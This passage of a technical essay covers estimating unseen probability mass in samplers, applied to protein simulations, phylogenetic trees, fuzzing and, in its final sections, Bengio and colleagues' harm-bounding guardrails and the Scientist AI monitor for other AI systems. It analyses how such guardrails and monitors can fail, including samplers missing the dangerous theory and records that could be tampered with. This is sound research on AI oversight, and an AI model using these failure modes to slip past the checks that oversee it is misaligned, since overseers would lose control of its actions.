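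Restarts also provide evidence about the modes a network has missed. Xu climbs from many random points to find modes, estimates each mode's weight with the Laplace approximation, and counts how many of the network's draws fall nearest to each one. To estimate the missing probability, Xu takes every mode whose share of the draws is below its share of the total weight and adds up the differences. On artificial targets this estimate was within 0.001 of the true value and took 2.7% as much computation as training the network. Unlike the formulas for restarts, it uses each mode's weight and doesn't depend on how often the climbs reached that mode.

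The method still depends on the climbs reaching every important mode at least once. Xu checks this by comparing the modes found by all the restarts with those found by a quarter of them. The check rejects the estimate if the full set finds at least 10% more modes or combined weight, or if modes that only one climb reached hold at least 5% of the weight. It accepted the estimate in 16 of 60 test runs, and in 15 of those the error was below 0.01. In the other run, 32 restarts found only four of the target's eight modes, the same four that eight restarts had found, and the estimate was wrong by 0.29.

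Combining restarts with a network's draws helps most when they tend to miss different modes. If the network assigns a mode 0.1% probability and 5% of random starts lead to it, 1,000 draws miss it 37% of the time, 100 restarts miss it 0.6% of the time, and both miss it about 0.2% of the time. But a narrow, isolated mode is hard for both methods to find. If one start in a million leads to it and the network's training never reached it, both methods will almost certainly miss it, however much posterior probability it holds.

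Xu also tried the method on a cluster of 13 atoms. The climbs found the most stable arrangement exactly. However, rotating the cluster does not change its energy, so each stable arrangement is a continuous family of positions with no single peak, and the plain Laplace approximation gives no finite weight for such a family. The list of arrangements was also sufficient only at low temperature.

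## Use in molecular simulation, evolutionary trees and software testing

Protein simulations, evolutionary trees and software tests involve too many possibilities to sum exactly. Researchers instead check their estimates by running the sampler for longer, comparing its results with those of a very long reference run, or simulating data for which they know the right answer.

### Shapes of a simulated protein

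A molecular dynamics simulation calculates how a protein's atoms move and records the protein's shape at regular intervals, in snapshots called frames. In the long run, the simulation visits shapes with probabilities that depend on their energy, so the frames are like draws from a posterior.

To compare two shapes, researchers lay one over the other and calculate the root-mean-square distance between matching atoms, or RMSD, in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre). Koukos and Glykos produce their curve of unseen probability against distance in five steps:

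1. Calculate the distance between every pair of frames.
2. Keep only every sth frame, and find the largest distance between neighbours in the thinned run. Repeat for larger values of s until this largest distance levels off, and use the smallest s at which it has done so.
3. Sort the remaining frames into clusters at a range of distance thresholds.
4. At each threshold, calculate the Good–Turing estimate with the clusters as species.
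5. Repeat for each possible starting frame and average the results.

Step 2 removes the near-copies that a window would otherwise have to exclude. It uses the largest distance because neighbouring frames can be alike whether the protein is stable or has not had time to change. If the largest distance never levels off, the program gives only a minimum for how different future shapes will be, and no probabilities.

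The program also forecasts the effect of doubling the simulation, which would add about N frames to a thinned run of N. The forecast is the distance at which the estimated unseen probability is 1/N, so on average one new frame should be farther than this from every earlier frame. The program presents this distance as a maximum, but even if the estimate is exact, at least one of N independent new frames will be farther away about 63% of the time.

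Koukos and Glykos tested the forecast on CLN025, a peptide (a short protein chain) of ten amino acids that folded and unfolded more than 50 times in a 5-microsecond simulation. From the first half of the run, they forecast that the most different new shape would be 2.42 Å from the closest earlier one, with a standard deviation of 0.08 Å. In the second half, the distance was 2.49 Å. The predicted probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies at other distances.

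The method failed the same test on a 14-amino-acid peptide from the protein LytA. The curve predicted from the first 1.3 microseconds did not match what happened later. The peptide folded only twice in 5 microseconds, and the second time its strands were misaligned. The method worked for CLN025 because the first half of that run already contained many foldings.

Some established checks did worse. The cosine content was 0.033 or less for both peptides, which researchers usually take as a sign of adequate sampling, but the LytA run was clearly too short. Researchers also often plot the distance from the starting shape and treat a flat line as a sign of convergence. Koukos and Glykos made such a plot for one unit of a large six-part protein, without its floppy loops, and the line was flat. However, the largest distance in step 2 had not levelled off, so their program gave no estimate.

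### Runs of 22 million frames

The original procedure stores the distance between every pair of frames. With 22 million frames, the most that Tsampazi and Glykos analysed, this would take about a petabyte of memory. Their new algorithm goes through the frames one at a time, keeps a single distance for each, and sorts these distances. It assigns the ith largest distance a probability of i/N. In the two runs they compare directly, the new curves are very close to the old ones.

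According to the paper, the stored distance is from each frame to its most dissimilar frame. A Good–Turing count requires the distance to the most similar frame, because a frame is a singleton only if no other frame is within the threshold. Suppose a protein spends half its time in each of two shapes 10 Å apart and visits both thousands of times. Every frame is about 10 Å from its most dissimilar frame, so the estimated unseen probability would be 100% at any threshold below that. The published curve for CLN025 starts at about 0.2 Å, which is too low for largest distances in a peptide that folds and unfolds, so the error may be in the description rather than the program.

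The forecasts for two proteins differ greatly. ROP, which has 126 amino acids, stayed folded in its 20-microsecond simulation, and doubling that run should produce a shape at most about 0.95 Å from those already seen. FipWW has only 34 amino acids, but its 15.5-microsecond run simulated folding, and doubling it could produce a shape as much as 10.98 Å away.

Tsampazi and Glykos suggest that a protein would count as stable if the probability of seeing a shape more than 1 Å from all earlier ones were below one in a billion. Counting frames cannot establish a probability that small, since even 22 million independent frames could not rule out a missing mass of one in ten million with 95% confidence.

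They also warn that choosing one spacing between frames means choosing one timescale. A side chain may flip in nanoseconds while the whole protein takes microseconds to fold. When a run mixes these timescales, the largest distance can level off more than once as the spacing increases. For the peptide 6NM2, this happened at spacings of about 110 and 230 frames. The program uses the longest timescale it finds, which is usually the safest choice because it avoids underestimating what remains unseen. The researchers have not noticed errors from mixed timescales, which they attribute to people designing simulations with one timescale in mind.

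Changes too slow to have happened during the run do not affect the curve. Koukos and Glykos note that no method could predict from the existing frames that another 50 nanoseconds would bring several new stable shapes. The low figure for ROP therefore applies to movements within the folded state, and does not measure the probability of a different fold that takes much longer to reach.

### Trees that no sampler has drawn

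Biologists use DNA and other data to work out which organisms share the most recent common ancestors. Each possible family tree is a theory, and there are about 34 million rooted trees for ten organisms and about 3 × 10^76 for 50. A tree's weight is an integral over all possible branch lengths, so sampling a tree does not immediately give its weight.

Counting repeats often fails too. Whidden and Matsen (2014), in *Quantifying MCMC Exploration of Phylogenetic Tree Space*, ran ten Markov chains of a billion steps each on 17 datasets and kept 7.5 million trees per dataset. In two datasets no tree appeared twice, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass would be 100%. In one of the two, nine organisms had identical DNA sequences and could be arranged within a tree in 2,027,025 ways. The data cannot distinguish between these arrangements, and the differences would matter to few biologists.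 Even so, the separate runs agreed to within 0.06 percentage points on how often each division of the organisms into two groups appeared.

Trees also share parts, so one can estimate the probability of trees that the sampler never drew. A clade is a group of all the descendants of one ancestor. Höhna and Drummond proposed calculating a tree's probability from the probabilities of its clades, and *The estimation of tree posterior probabilities using conditional clade probability distributions* (Larget, 2013) improved the method. Larget's version starts with all the organisms and multiplies together the probabilities of the tree's splits. The probability of a split is how often the sampled trees that contain a clade divide it in that way.

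Berling, Klawitter and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Bayesian phylogenetic point estimation using a tree distribution*, give an example with five organisms, A to E, and seven sampled trees. Every sampled tree contains the clade ABC. Three of the seven begin by splitting ABC from DE, two by splitting off E and two by splitting off D. ABC itself splits into AB and C in three trees and into A and BC in four. Multiplying the frequencies gives six possible trees:

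| First split | Split of ABC | Times sampled | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC and DE | AB and C | 3 | 3/7 × 3/7 = 9/49 |
| ABCD and E | A and BC | 2 | 2/7 × 4/7 = 8/49 |
| ABCE and D | A and BC | 2 | 2/7 × 4/7 = 8/49 |
| ABC and DE | A and BC | 0 | 3/7 × 4/7 = 12/49 |
| ABCD and E | AB and C | 0 | 2/7 × 3/7 = 6/49 |
| ABCE and D | AB and C | 0 | 2/7 × 3/7 = 6/49 |

The sampler never drew the most probable tree. The three sampled trees have an estimated total probability of 25/49, so the estimated missing mass is 49%. Good–Turing would give 0%, because each sampled tree appeared at least twice. Larget proposed the total probability of the sampled trees as a measure of how thorough a sample is.

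The method assumes that once two separate clades exist, they split independently of each other. A richer version of the model lets a clade's split also depend on its sibling, the other half of the split that produced it. In the example, ABC splits into AB and C only when its sibling is DE, so the richer model contains just the three sampled trees and estimates the missing mass as zero. The same seven draws therefore give an estimate of 49% or 0%, depending on how much independence the analyst assumes.

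### Testing the clade-based estimates

For small problems, researchers can compare the estimates with visit frequencies from a reference run long enough to make those frequencies accurate. Berling and colleagues simulated DNA for 10 and 20 organisms and used 100,000 sampled trees per dataset as the reference. With between 100 and 10,000 sampled trees, the model in the table generally came closest to the reference probabilities. A simpler model that uses only the frequencies of clades did better with fewer trees. Plain visit frequencies were most accurate only with very large samples.

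Reference runs soon become impractical. Berling and colleagues calculate that estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million tree takes at least 100 million samples, or more than three years at one sample a second. For larger problems they simulated the data from a known tree and checked whether the sampler's output included it:

| Sampled trees | 20 organisms: true tree in the sample | 50 organisms: true tree in the sample | 50 organisms: true tree in the clade-based model |
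|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.8% | 0% | 80.5% |
| 10,000 | 98.2% | 2.5% | 98% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 3.5% | 99.5% |

These percentages also estimate the missing mass. The tree used to simulate each dataset is an exact draw from the posterior given that dataset, as in bidirectional Monte Carlo, so the share of simulations in which the sample lacks that tree estimates the average missing mass. With 30,000 sampled trees, this estimate is about 1% for 20 organisms and about 96% for 50.

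The last column shows that the clade-based model includes nearly all of the posterior probability, but not whether it gives each tree the right share. Klawitter and Drummond (2025) tested this in *Bayesian Credible Sets for Phylogenetic Tree Topologies*, running 250 simulations in each of six settings and sampling 10,000 trees per simulation. If a model is accurate, the set of its most probable trees that holds 50% of the probability should include the true tree in 50% of simulations, and the same should be true of any other percentage. The model in the table did well in the three easier settings, which had 40, 50 and 100 organisms, and was slightly off in the other three. The simpler model, which uses only clade frequencies, failed in all six.

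### Islands of trees

The independence assumption does most damage when the posterior has separate modes. Suppose that the left side of a tree can have arrangement P or Q and the right side can have R or S, and that only two combinations fit the data: P with R, which has 80% of the posterior, and Q with S, which has 20%. A clade-based model sees P in 80% of the trees and R in 80%, and multiplies:

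| Tree | True probability | Clade-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| P with R | 80% | 64% |
| Q with S | 20% | 4% |
| P with S | 0% | 16% |
| Q with R | 0% | 16% |

If the sampler has drawn both real trees, the true missing mass is zero, but the model estimates it at 32%. The model also assigns the smaller mode a fifth of its true probability.

Whidden and Matsen found this pattern in real data. Their dataset DS1 has genetic sequences from 27 organisms, and its posterior has two islands of trees. Clade-based estimates were too low for trees on the smaller island and too high for trees between the two islands. Some of the trees in between were very unlikely but were given more than 1% of the probability. The method generally did well on datasets without islands. *Generalizing Tree Probability Estimation via Bayesian Networks* (2018) also reports strong bias on real data.

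The central trees of the two islands in DS1 are only two rearrangements apart, but the tree between them was so improbable that no run visited it. Chains had to take longer routes between the islands, and one crossed only four times in 100 million steps. The smaller island has about 20% of the posterior probability.

Biologists usually stop sampling when separate runs agree on how often each grouping appears. Whidden and Matsen ran ten tests on DS1 with the default settings of MrBayes, a widely used program, and stopped each test when its two runs agreed closely. In two of the tests, neither run had found the smaller island, and four groupings appeared to have 95–99% support when their true support was 75–80%. More runs helped but were not always enough. In one test without the extra "hot" chains that help a sampler cross between modes, all eight runs missed the island but still passed the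 common checks and stopped after 740,000 steps.

A clade-based model cannot correct a sample that has missed an island of trees. It gives probability to an unsampled tree only if the tree's parts appear in sampled trees. The missed island can contain clades that the visited island lacks, and every tree with such a clade gets a probability of zero. In DS1, the model spreads probability too widely when the sampler has found both islands, and can leave out the second island when the sampler has found only one.

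### Software that has not crashed yet

A fuzzer tests software by feeding it many random inputs and watching for failures. *STADS* (2018) treats this as a search for species, where each input is a draw and its species is the path it takes through the program's code. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* uses the Good–Turing estimate as the residual risk of a test that has found no vulnerability.

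Suppose a fuzzer has run ten million inputs without a failure, and 50 paths have been taken exactly once. The chance that the next input takes a new path is about five in a million. If every input that triggers an undiscovered bug takes a new path, the chance that the next input reveals a bug is no higher. At 1,000 inputs a second, the fuzzer would find a new path about every three minutes. The estimate does not cover bugs on paths already taken, such as a division that fails only when the divisor is zero.

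*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the estimate to security. The estimate can indicate the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the tester missed, if the attacker has similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer of similar or lower efficiency. An attacker with a better fuzzer samples from a different distribution, in which dangerous inputs may be far more common.

Many fuzzers also change the distribution they draw inputs from as they run. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and tries variations of it, so the draws are no longer independent or identically distributed. *STADS* lists the size of the resulting bias and how to correct it among its research questions, and *Assurances in Software Testing* calls for methods that work when the current assumptions fail.

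The bias can be very large just after a discovery. Suppose the first 999,999 inputs all take paths that other inputs have also taken, and the millionth has a valid file header and reaches code that has never run before. The fuzzer now makes half its inputs by varying this one, and a tenth of those variations take another new path. The chance that the next input takes a new path is 5%, but the Good–Turing estimate is one in a million, which is 50,000 times too low. If the fuzzer keeps finding new paths at that rate and none repeats, the estimate after another 10,000 inputs is about 0.05%, still 100 times too low.

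One correction is to count only recent inputs. The last 10,000 would give the correct 5% here, but a smaller sample makes it harder to rule out small risks. Another correction is to stop the fuzzer from learning and run a fresh batch of inputs, which are then independent draws from a fixed distribution. This measures the risk from the frozen fuzzer, but one that kept learning might find more.

Sensitivity analysis is an easier case because the analyst controls the draws. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines health, education and income, and a country's rank depends on how these are weighted. To test how robust the ranking is, an analyst can draw many random sets of weights, treat each distinct ranking as a species, and use Good–Turing to estimate the probability of rankings not yet seen. This estimate also limits the error in comparisons between two countries. If the rankings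 found so far have 96% of the probability, and country X is ahead of country Y in 70% of that, then X is ahead for between 67% and 71% of all possible weights. The calculation is the same as for arrows in Bayesian networks, except that the 96% is estimated rather than exact.

### Checks that share the sampler's blind spot

Splitting a run in half, as in the CLN025 test, shows whether an estimate from the first half predicts what the same sampler will find in the second. It cannot detect a region that neither half reaches. If a chain is stuck in one of two equal modes, the estimate will correctly predict that the second half finds almost nothing new.

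A longer reference run can reach more of the posterior, but it can still miss an island. At the rate Whidden and Matsen observed, each of their billion-step runs on DS1 would cross between the islands about 40 times. If crossing had been a thousand times rarer, only about one run in 25 would have crossed. Ten runs that started on the same island would then probably all have missed the other island and agreed with one another. Whidden and Matsen acknowledge that neither of the convergence measures they studied can detect an island that no run has sampled.

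Simulated data provide a stronger test because the true tree does not come from the sampler. If every simulated dataset had an island with 20% of the posterior and the sampler always missed it, a fifth of the true trees would be on that island and missing from the samples. Software testers can similarly plant bugs in a program and count how many the fuzzer finds, although planted bugs may be easier to find than real ones.

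This test averages over simulated datasets, and real data may have islands that the simulations lack. The published version of *Quantifying MCMC Exploration of Phylogenetic Tree Space* repeats the analysis with a more realistic model of how DNA changes. The islands in DS1 remained, but most signs of islands in the DS6 dataset disappeared. A poor fit between model and data can therefore create islands, and simulations lack islands of this kind because simulated data always fit the model that produced them.

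## From missing mass to a bound on harm

A bound on harm is a harder test of a sampler than any of these scientific uses, because one theory that the sampler never visited can change the answer completely. Bengio and colleagues derived such a bound in 2024 for a guardrail, a check that runs before an AI system acts and blocks any action with too high a chance of causing harm. Their proofs use exact posterior probabilities, but a sampler provides only the theories it has found, so the guarantee depends on what it has missed.

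### The most pessimistic plausible theory

Averaging over theories can hide the prediction of a correct minority, so Bengio and colleagues use the most pessimistic prediction instead. But taking the maximum predicted harm over every theory with nonzero probability would block almost every action, so the bound needs a rule for excluding theories.

For independent observations from a fixed source, the rule is to find the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, and to use its prediction as an upper bound on harm. Once the true theory is the most probable one, any theory with a larger product must predict at least as much harm as the true theory does. The proof does not establish how much data this takes, and it fails when an agent's earlier results influence what it does next, because the observations are then no longer independent.

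A second result allows any kind of data:

1. Take one divided by the true theory's posterior. If the data really come from that theory, this number never rises on average as observations arrive. A positive quantity of this kind has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. More generally, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.
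2. Rank the theories by posterior. A theory is plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Choose α below δ times the true theory's prior. The true theory then stays in the plausible set, so its predicted chance of harm is at most the highest in the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every moment and for every proposed action.

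In the earlier pipeline example, the chance of an explosion is 0.9 under theory 9 and 0.01 under the others, so the posterior average is 0.08.

| α | Plausible theories | Highest predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.004 | All ten | 0.9 |

If the leak is in section 9, which has a prior of 0.10, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. Only the last row meets this condition.

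Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound that needs no plausible set. It divides the largest product of posterior and harm by δ times the true theory's prior. Here that is 0.072/0.005, or 14.4, which is above 1 and so places no limit on a probability.

The lower bound on the true theory's posterior cannot be raised in general. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a 5% chance, a rival theory gives it 100%, and both give the same probabilities to everything afterwards. If the true theory's prior is small and that observation occurs, its posterior falls to about a twentieth of its prior and stays there.

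More data also can't distinguish theories that predict the same data. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about when harm occurs with one about when someone records harm. Their predictions match as long as the recording works, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. If the second theory has 1,000 times the prior of the first, the first theory's posterior never rises above 0.1%. A sampler that makes 300 independent draws would miss the first theory about three times in four, although it may be the only one under which tampering with the records is harm.

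### The exploding bandit

The researchers tested the guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between "arms" with unknown average rewards. The ten arms each have a random list of ten features that are either present or absent. A hidden list determines which features count towards the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. Each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all have the same prior. The agent updates its posterior after every pull and favours arms with high expected reward.

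If a reward exceeds a threshold, set at about the average payout of the best arm, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers chose this rule to imitate cases where what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. The guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated chance of exploding is above a limit C, and the episode ends if it blocks all ten. The table shows the results over 10,000 episodes:

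| Harm estimate that the guardrail uses | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|
| Prediction of the true theory (a "cheating" comparison) | Almost no deaths when C is small, but many when C is 0.1 |
| Average over the posterior | No deaths when C is small, frequent deaths when C is larger, and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Highest in the plausible set, α near 1 | Few blocked arms and frequent deaths, with more reward up to a point |
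| Highest in the plausible set, middling α | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Highest in the plausible set, α near 0 | Almost every arm blocked, few deaths and little reward |
| Theory with the largest product of posterior and harm | About as cautious as the plausible set with a small α |

Even the cheating guardrail fails at C = 0.1 because small risks accumulate. If each of 25 pulls has a 10% chance of explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

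In a second test the agent chose arms at random with no guardrail, and the researchers checked how often the bound was at least as high as the true chance of explosion. The theorem guarantees this at least 1 − 1,024α of the time, so it guarantees nothing once α reaches 1/1,024. With larger values of α, the bound held much more often than guaranteed, but it was usually too low for arms whose true chance of exploding was 0.5. The good overall rate came from safer arms, so with a large α the bound fails mainly on the dangerous actions that the guardrail is meant to stop.

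Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes its tests as toy settings that allow exact Bayesian calculations, so the experiment has no missing mass. A 95% guarantee for the bandit requires α to be below about 0.00005. A sampler would need about 61,000 independent draws, 60 times the number of theories, to have a 95% chance of seeing a theory with that posterior probability.

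### What a bound on the missing mass adds

Suppose that an analyst has an upper bound m on the missing mass. The average harm over the posterior is easy to correct, because the unseen theories add at most m:

average harm ≤ Σ (w/V) × h, summed over the theories found, + m

w is a theory's weight, V is the total weight of the theories found, and h is the theory's predicted chance of harm. Dividing by V instead of Z overstates the posterior of every theory found, so it never understates their contribution to the bound on harm.

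If the limit on harm is 1%, the missing mass m must be below 1%. An analyst can show this with about 300 fresh independent draws that find nothing new. But in the pipeline example, the average can be 0.08 when the true chance is 0.9.

For the worst-case bound, we need to know whether any unseen theory could be plausible. Each one has a posterior of at most m. Let G be the combined posterior of the found theories that are each likelier than m. All of these rank above every unseen theory, so an unseen theory is plausible only if its posterior is at least α × G. Therefore

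if m < α × G, no unseen theory is plausible

The worst-case bound is then the highest harm among the found theories that pass the plausibility test. The test depends only on their weights, because Z cancels. Unseen theories that belong higher in the ranking would make the test stricter, so missing them can let extra theories pass but never exclude a plausible one. To calculate G safely, the analyst can use the lowest posterior that each found theory could have, (1 − m) × w/V.

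For example, suppose m is 0.1%, and two found theories have posteriors of 60% and 30%, so G is at least 90%. With α = 1%, an unseen theory would need a posterior of at least 0.9% to be plausible, which is more than m, so none is. With α = 0.1%, the minimum is between 0.09% and 0.1%, so the sampler could have missed a plausible theory. In the pipeline, the missing mass is 0.16, and only theories 3 and 4 are likelier than that. Together they have half of the posterior, so the condition holds only if α is above 0.32.

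This condition is stricter than necessary for the harm guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior is above α, so m < α is enough to ensure that the sampler has found it, however small G is. The argument also uses m only to bound the probability of a single unseen theory, so a bound on the most probable unseen theory would work just as well, even if thousands of improbable unseen theories together hold most of the posterior.

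Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the plausible set, with a trained network or by Monte Carlo sampling, is "much more difficult" than approximating the posterior. A theory with a posterior of one in ten million barely affects most averages, but if it is plausible and predicts a disaster, it alone determines the worst-case bound.

### The cost in draws

Suppose the true theory has a prior of 2^−20, about one in a million, and δ is 0.05. Then α must be below 0.05 × 2^−20, or about 4.8 × 10^−8. A sampler needs about 63 million independent posterior draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a particular theory with a posterior of 4.8 × 10^−8.

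The total risk of failure is then almost 10%, because the true theory's posterior may fall below the floor and the sampler may miss it even if it does not. Reducing the total to 5% takes about 120 million draws. Stronger claims about the sample cost more:

| What the draws must achieve, with α = 4.8 × 10^−8 | Independent draws |
|---|---|
| Find the true theory | 63 million |
| Find every theory with a posterior of at least α | 420 million |
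| Reduce the average missing mass to α, if the jth theory's posterior is proportional to 1/j² | 200 trillion |

The last row shows why the total missing mass is often the wrong target for a worst-case bound. When the tail is heavy, the sampler would have to find an enormous number of theories to make that mass small, each too improbable to be plausible.

A prior of 2^−20 is high for a theory about the real world. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 work on safety from honesty favours priors that fall exponentially with the length of a theory's description. If each extra bit halves the prior, 2^−20 corresponds to a 20-bit description, which is less than three characters of ordinary text. A 100-bit theory would need about 8 × 10^31 draws.

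These figures allow for unlucky data. When the data distinguish well between theories, the true theory's posterior usually rises far above the floor, and a short run finds it. But nobody can tell from the run alone whether this has happened. With 1,000 draws, the sampler has at least a 95% chance of finding a theory only if that theory's posterior is at least 0.3%, so the guarantee covers only true theories with priors of 6% or more.

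The theorem covers all future decisions at once, but the posterior changes with each observation, so each new posterior needs a new sample, which has its own chance of missing the true theory. To keep the total risk from sampling at 5% over 100 decisions, the analyst can allow a 0.05% risk for each, which raises the number of draws per decision from 63 million to about 160 million. Reusing draws for several actions under the same posterior reduces the number needed.

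### Searching for harm directly

A guardrail could search for a dangerous theory instead of waiting for one to appear among its samples. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest drawing theories at a low or gradually falling temperature, which concentrates the draws where the quantity being maximised is highest.

If a search finds a plausible theory that predicts harm, the guardrail can block the action without knowing the missing mass. It can judge plausibility by comparing the theory's weight with the weights of the others found so far. Later discoveries might push the theory out of the plausible set, in which case the guardrail was too cautious. But if the search finds no such theory, the action may still be dangerous. That result supports allowing the action only if there is independent reason to think the search would have found such a theory if one existed.

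The plausible set can be small even when posterior sampling needs many draws to find a given member. Bengio and colleagues prove that the set is finite, and their argument implies that it has at most about 1 + ln(1/p)/α members, where p is the posterior of the most probable theory. If p is 99.9% and α is 4.8 × 10^−8, at most about 21,000 theories are plausible. A sampler that drew evenly from this set would find any given member with 95% probability in 63,000 draws, a thousandth of the number that posterior sampling needs. Nobody has shown how to build such a sampler for a large problem.

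The sampler can also draw theories in proportion to posterior times predicted harm, because it can compute the weight and prediction of any theory it visits. If A is the average harm over the posterior, a theory with posterior p and predicted harm h is drawn with probability p × h/A. A theory with a posterior of 4.8 × 10^−8 that predicts a 90% chance of disaster takes about 700,000 draws to find with 95% probability if A is 1%, and about 70 if A is one in a million.

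The same reasoning gives a guarantee for a guardrail that should permit an action only if the true chance of harm is at most C. If the true theory has a posterior of at least α and predicts a chance of harm above C, each harm-weighted draw has a probability of at least α × C/A of selecting it. About 3A/(α × C) draws are then enough to include it with 95% probability. With C = 1% and A = one in a million, that is about 6,300 draws. If A is also 1%, the method saves no draws, and the number needed is 63 million again.

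However, A also depends on theories that have not been sampled. If N ordinary posterior draws all predict essentially no harm, A is at most about 3/N with 95% confidence. For C = 1%, the smallest sufficient total is then about 274,000 draws, half of them ordinary and half harm-weighted. The bound on the true theory's posterior, the bound on A and the harm-weighted search each have a 5% probability of failing, so the probability that at least one fails is at most 15%.

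This calculation assumes exact, independent draws from both distributions. That is a strong assumption for the harm-weighted distribution, because most of its probability may lie on theories that the ordinary sampler has never visited. A Markov chain that starts among mildly risky theories can get stuck there, just as an ordinary chain can get stuck in one mode. The harm-weighted sampling also has to start over for each proposed action, because each action has its own predicted harms.

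### Coarser theories and refusing to act

Grouping theories raises their priors. If a group of 1,024 theories, each with a prior of 2^−20, counts as one theory, its prior is 2^−10. The guarantee then only requires α to be below about 0.00005, and finding the group takes about 61,000 draws instead of 63 million.

This works without loss if the members of a group make the same predictions about the data and about harm. If they agree about the data but not about harm, the group must use the highest harm prediction among its members, and finding it may take a separate search. If they disagree about the data, the observations may rule out every member except the true theory, so the group's posterior can fall as low as the true theory's. Averaging within a group can understate the harm. In the pipeline example, the group of sections 6 to 10 has a posterior of 0.20 and an average predicted chance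 of an explosion of 0.37, although theory 9 predicts 0.9.

Bengio and colleagues propose the related idea of deriving bounds from partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. This could also avoid the need for a prior that includes a complete and correct model of the world. They leave such bounds as an open problem.

A guardrail can also block actions when m is too large. Under the average-harm bound, it blocks an action if the harm from found theories plus m exceeds the limit. Under the worst-case bound, it blocks an action if an unseen theory could be plausible. Both rules are safe if m is valid, but they can be very restrictive. If m is 0.3%, a guardrail with a limit of 0.1% blocks every action.

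Refusal protects the user only if doing nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues (2026) assume that withholding a prediction is the conservative choice, and they note that cases where withholding carries risk need a separate analysis. A more basic problem is that a stuck sampler usually produces a small estimate of m, so a guardrail that relies on this estimate permits the action when it should refuse.

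### Work since 2024

Much of the follow-up concerns Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's design for a system that predicts events without having goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it as a guardrail for other AI systems. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an output violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety policy, and block the output if that probability is too high. It could also reject questions with a very improbable premise, because conditional probabilities become undefined when the premise has probability zero.

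The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives a more formal account. Its guardrail compares the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm) if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it, and blocks the release when the increase reaches a threshold. Both figures estimate the average over the posterior rather than the maximum over plausible theories.

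The predictor can calculate an answer directly with a neural network, or average over a small set of explanatory statements that a second network generates. If the second network never generates the explanation that predicts harm, the average leaves it out. In the pipeline example, a sampler that misses theory 9 estimates the chance of an explosion at 1% when the posterior average is 8%. These estimates differ by about 2.2 in log-odds, so a safety margin would need to be at least that large.

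Bengio and colleagues recommend conservative margins and refusal when the approximation error may be large, but they do not calculate that error. They assume that the predictor converges to the posterior as training continues, and leave quantifying the uncertainty from limited computation to future work. Even this convergence holds only on average over the questions the system is likely to face, so the predictor may still be overconfident on rare ones.

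The paper's main theorem instead bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The bound is the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training, and the largest factor by which training can raise that share. Neither can be computed directly in practice. The paper explicitly excludes harm from uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and a sampler's failure to find an explanation is usually a mistake of that kind.

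*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a neutral estimator that oversees a generator of ideas. LawZero, which is developing the system, expects it to monitor the most capable AI models. Neither these descriptions nor the two technical papers give an upper bound on the posterior probability of explanations the system has not considered.

Other recent work tries to make samplers miss less of the distribution. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) calls mode coverage a central practical concern for learned samplers, and analyses exploration strategies by their regret, a measure of how much is lost by sampling imperfectly while learning. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) describes how Monte Carlo exploration can supply training examples that improve coverage, and *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training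 in GFlowNets* (2026) uses auxiliary networks to steer training towards regions where the main sampler has large errors. These methods can make a missed mode less likely, but a guardrail also needs an estimate of the probability still missing. Xu's restart method provides one, but it leaves out any mode that the restarts missed.

The method in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) can give a guaranteed upper limit on how likely a language model is to produce harmful text. It follows a tree of possible continuations, keeping the likeliest next tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step until they reach a chosen share of the probability. If that share is 99% and no cap on the number of tokens cuts the selection short, the tree covers at least 0.99^20, or 82%, of the probability after 20 steps. At most 18% is unexplored, so the upper limit is the probability of harm found in the tree plus 18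 percentage points. Keeping 99.9% at each step reduces the unexplored share to at most 2%, but requires a larger tree.

This works because the model's probabilities at each step add up to exactly 1, so we can compute the mass of a discarded branch without exploring it. A generative flow network also builds theories step by step, and the same calculation would bound the unexplored mass under the network's own distribution, though not under the posterior.
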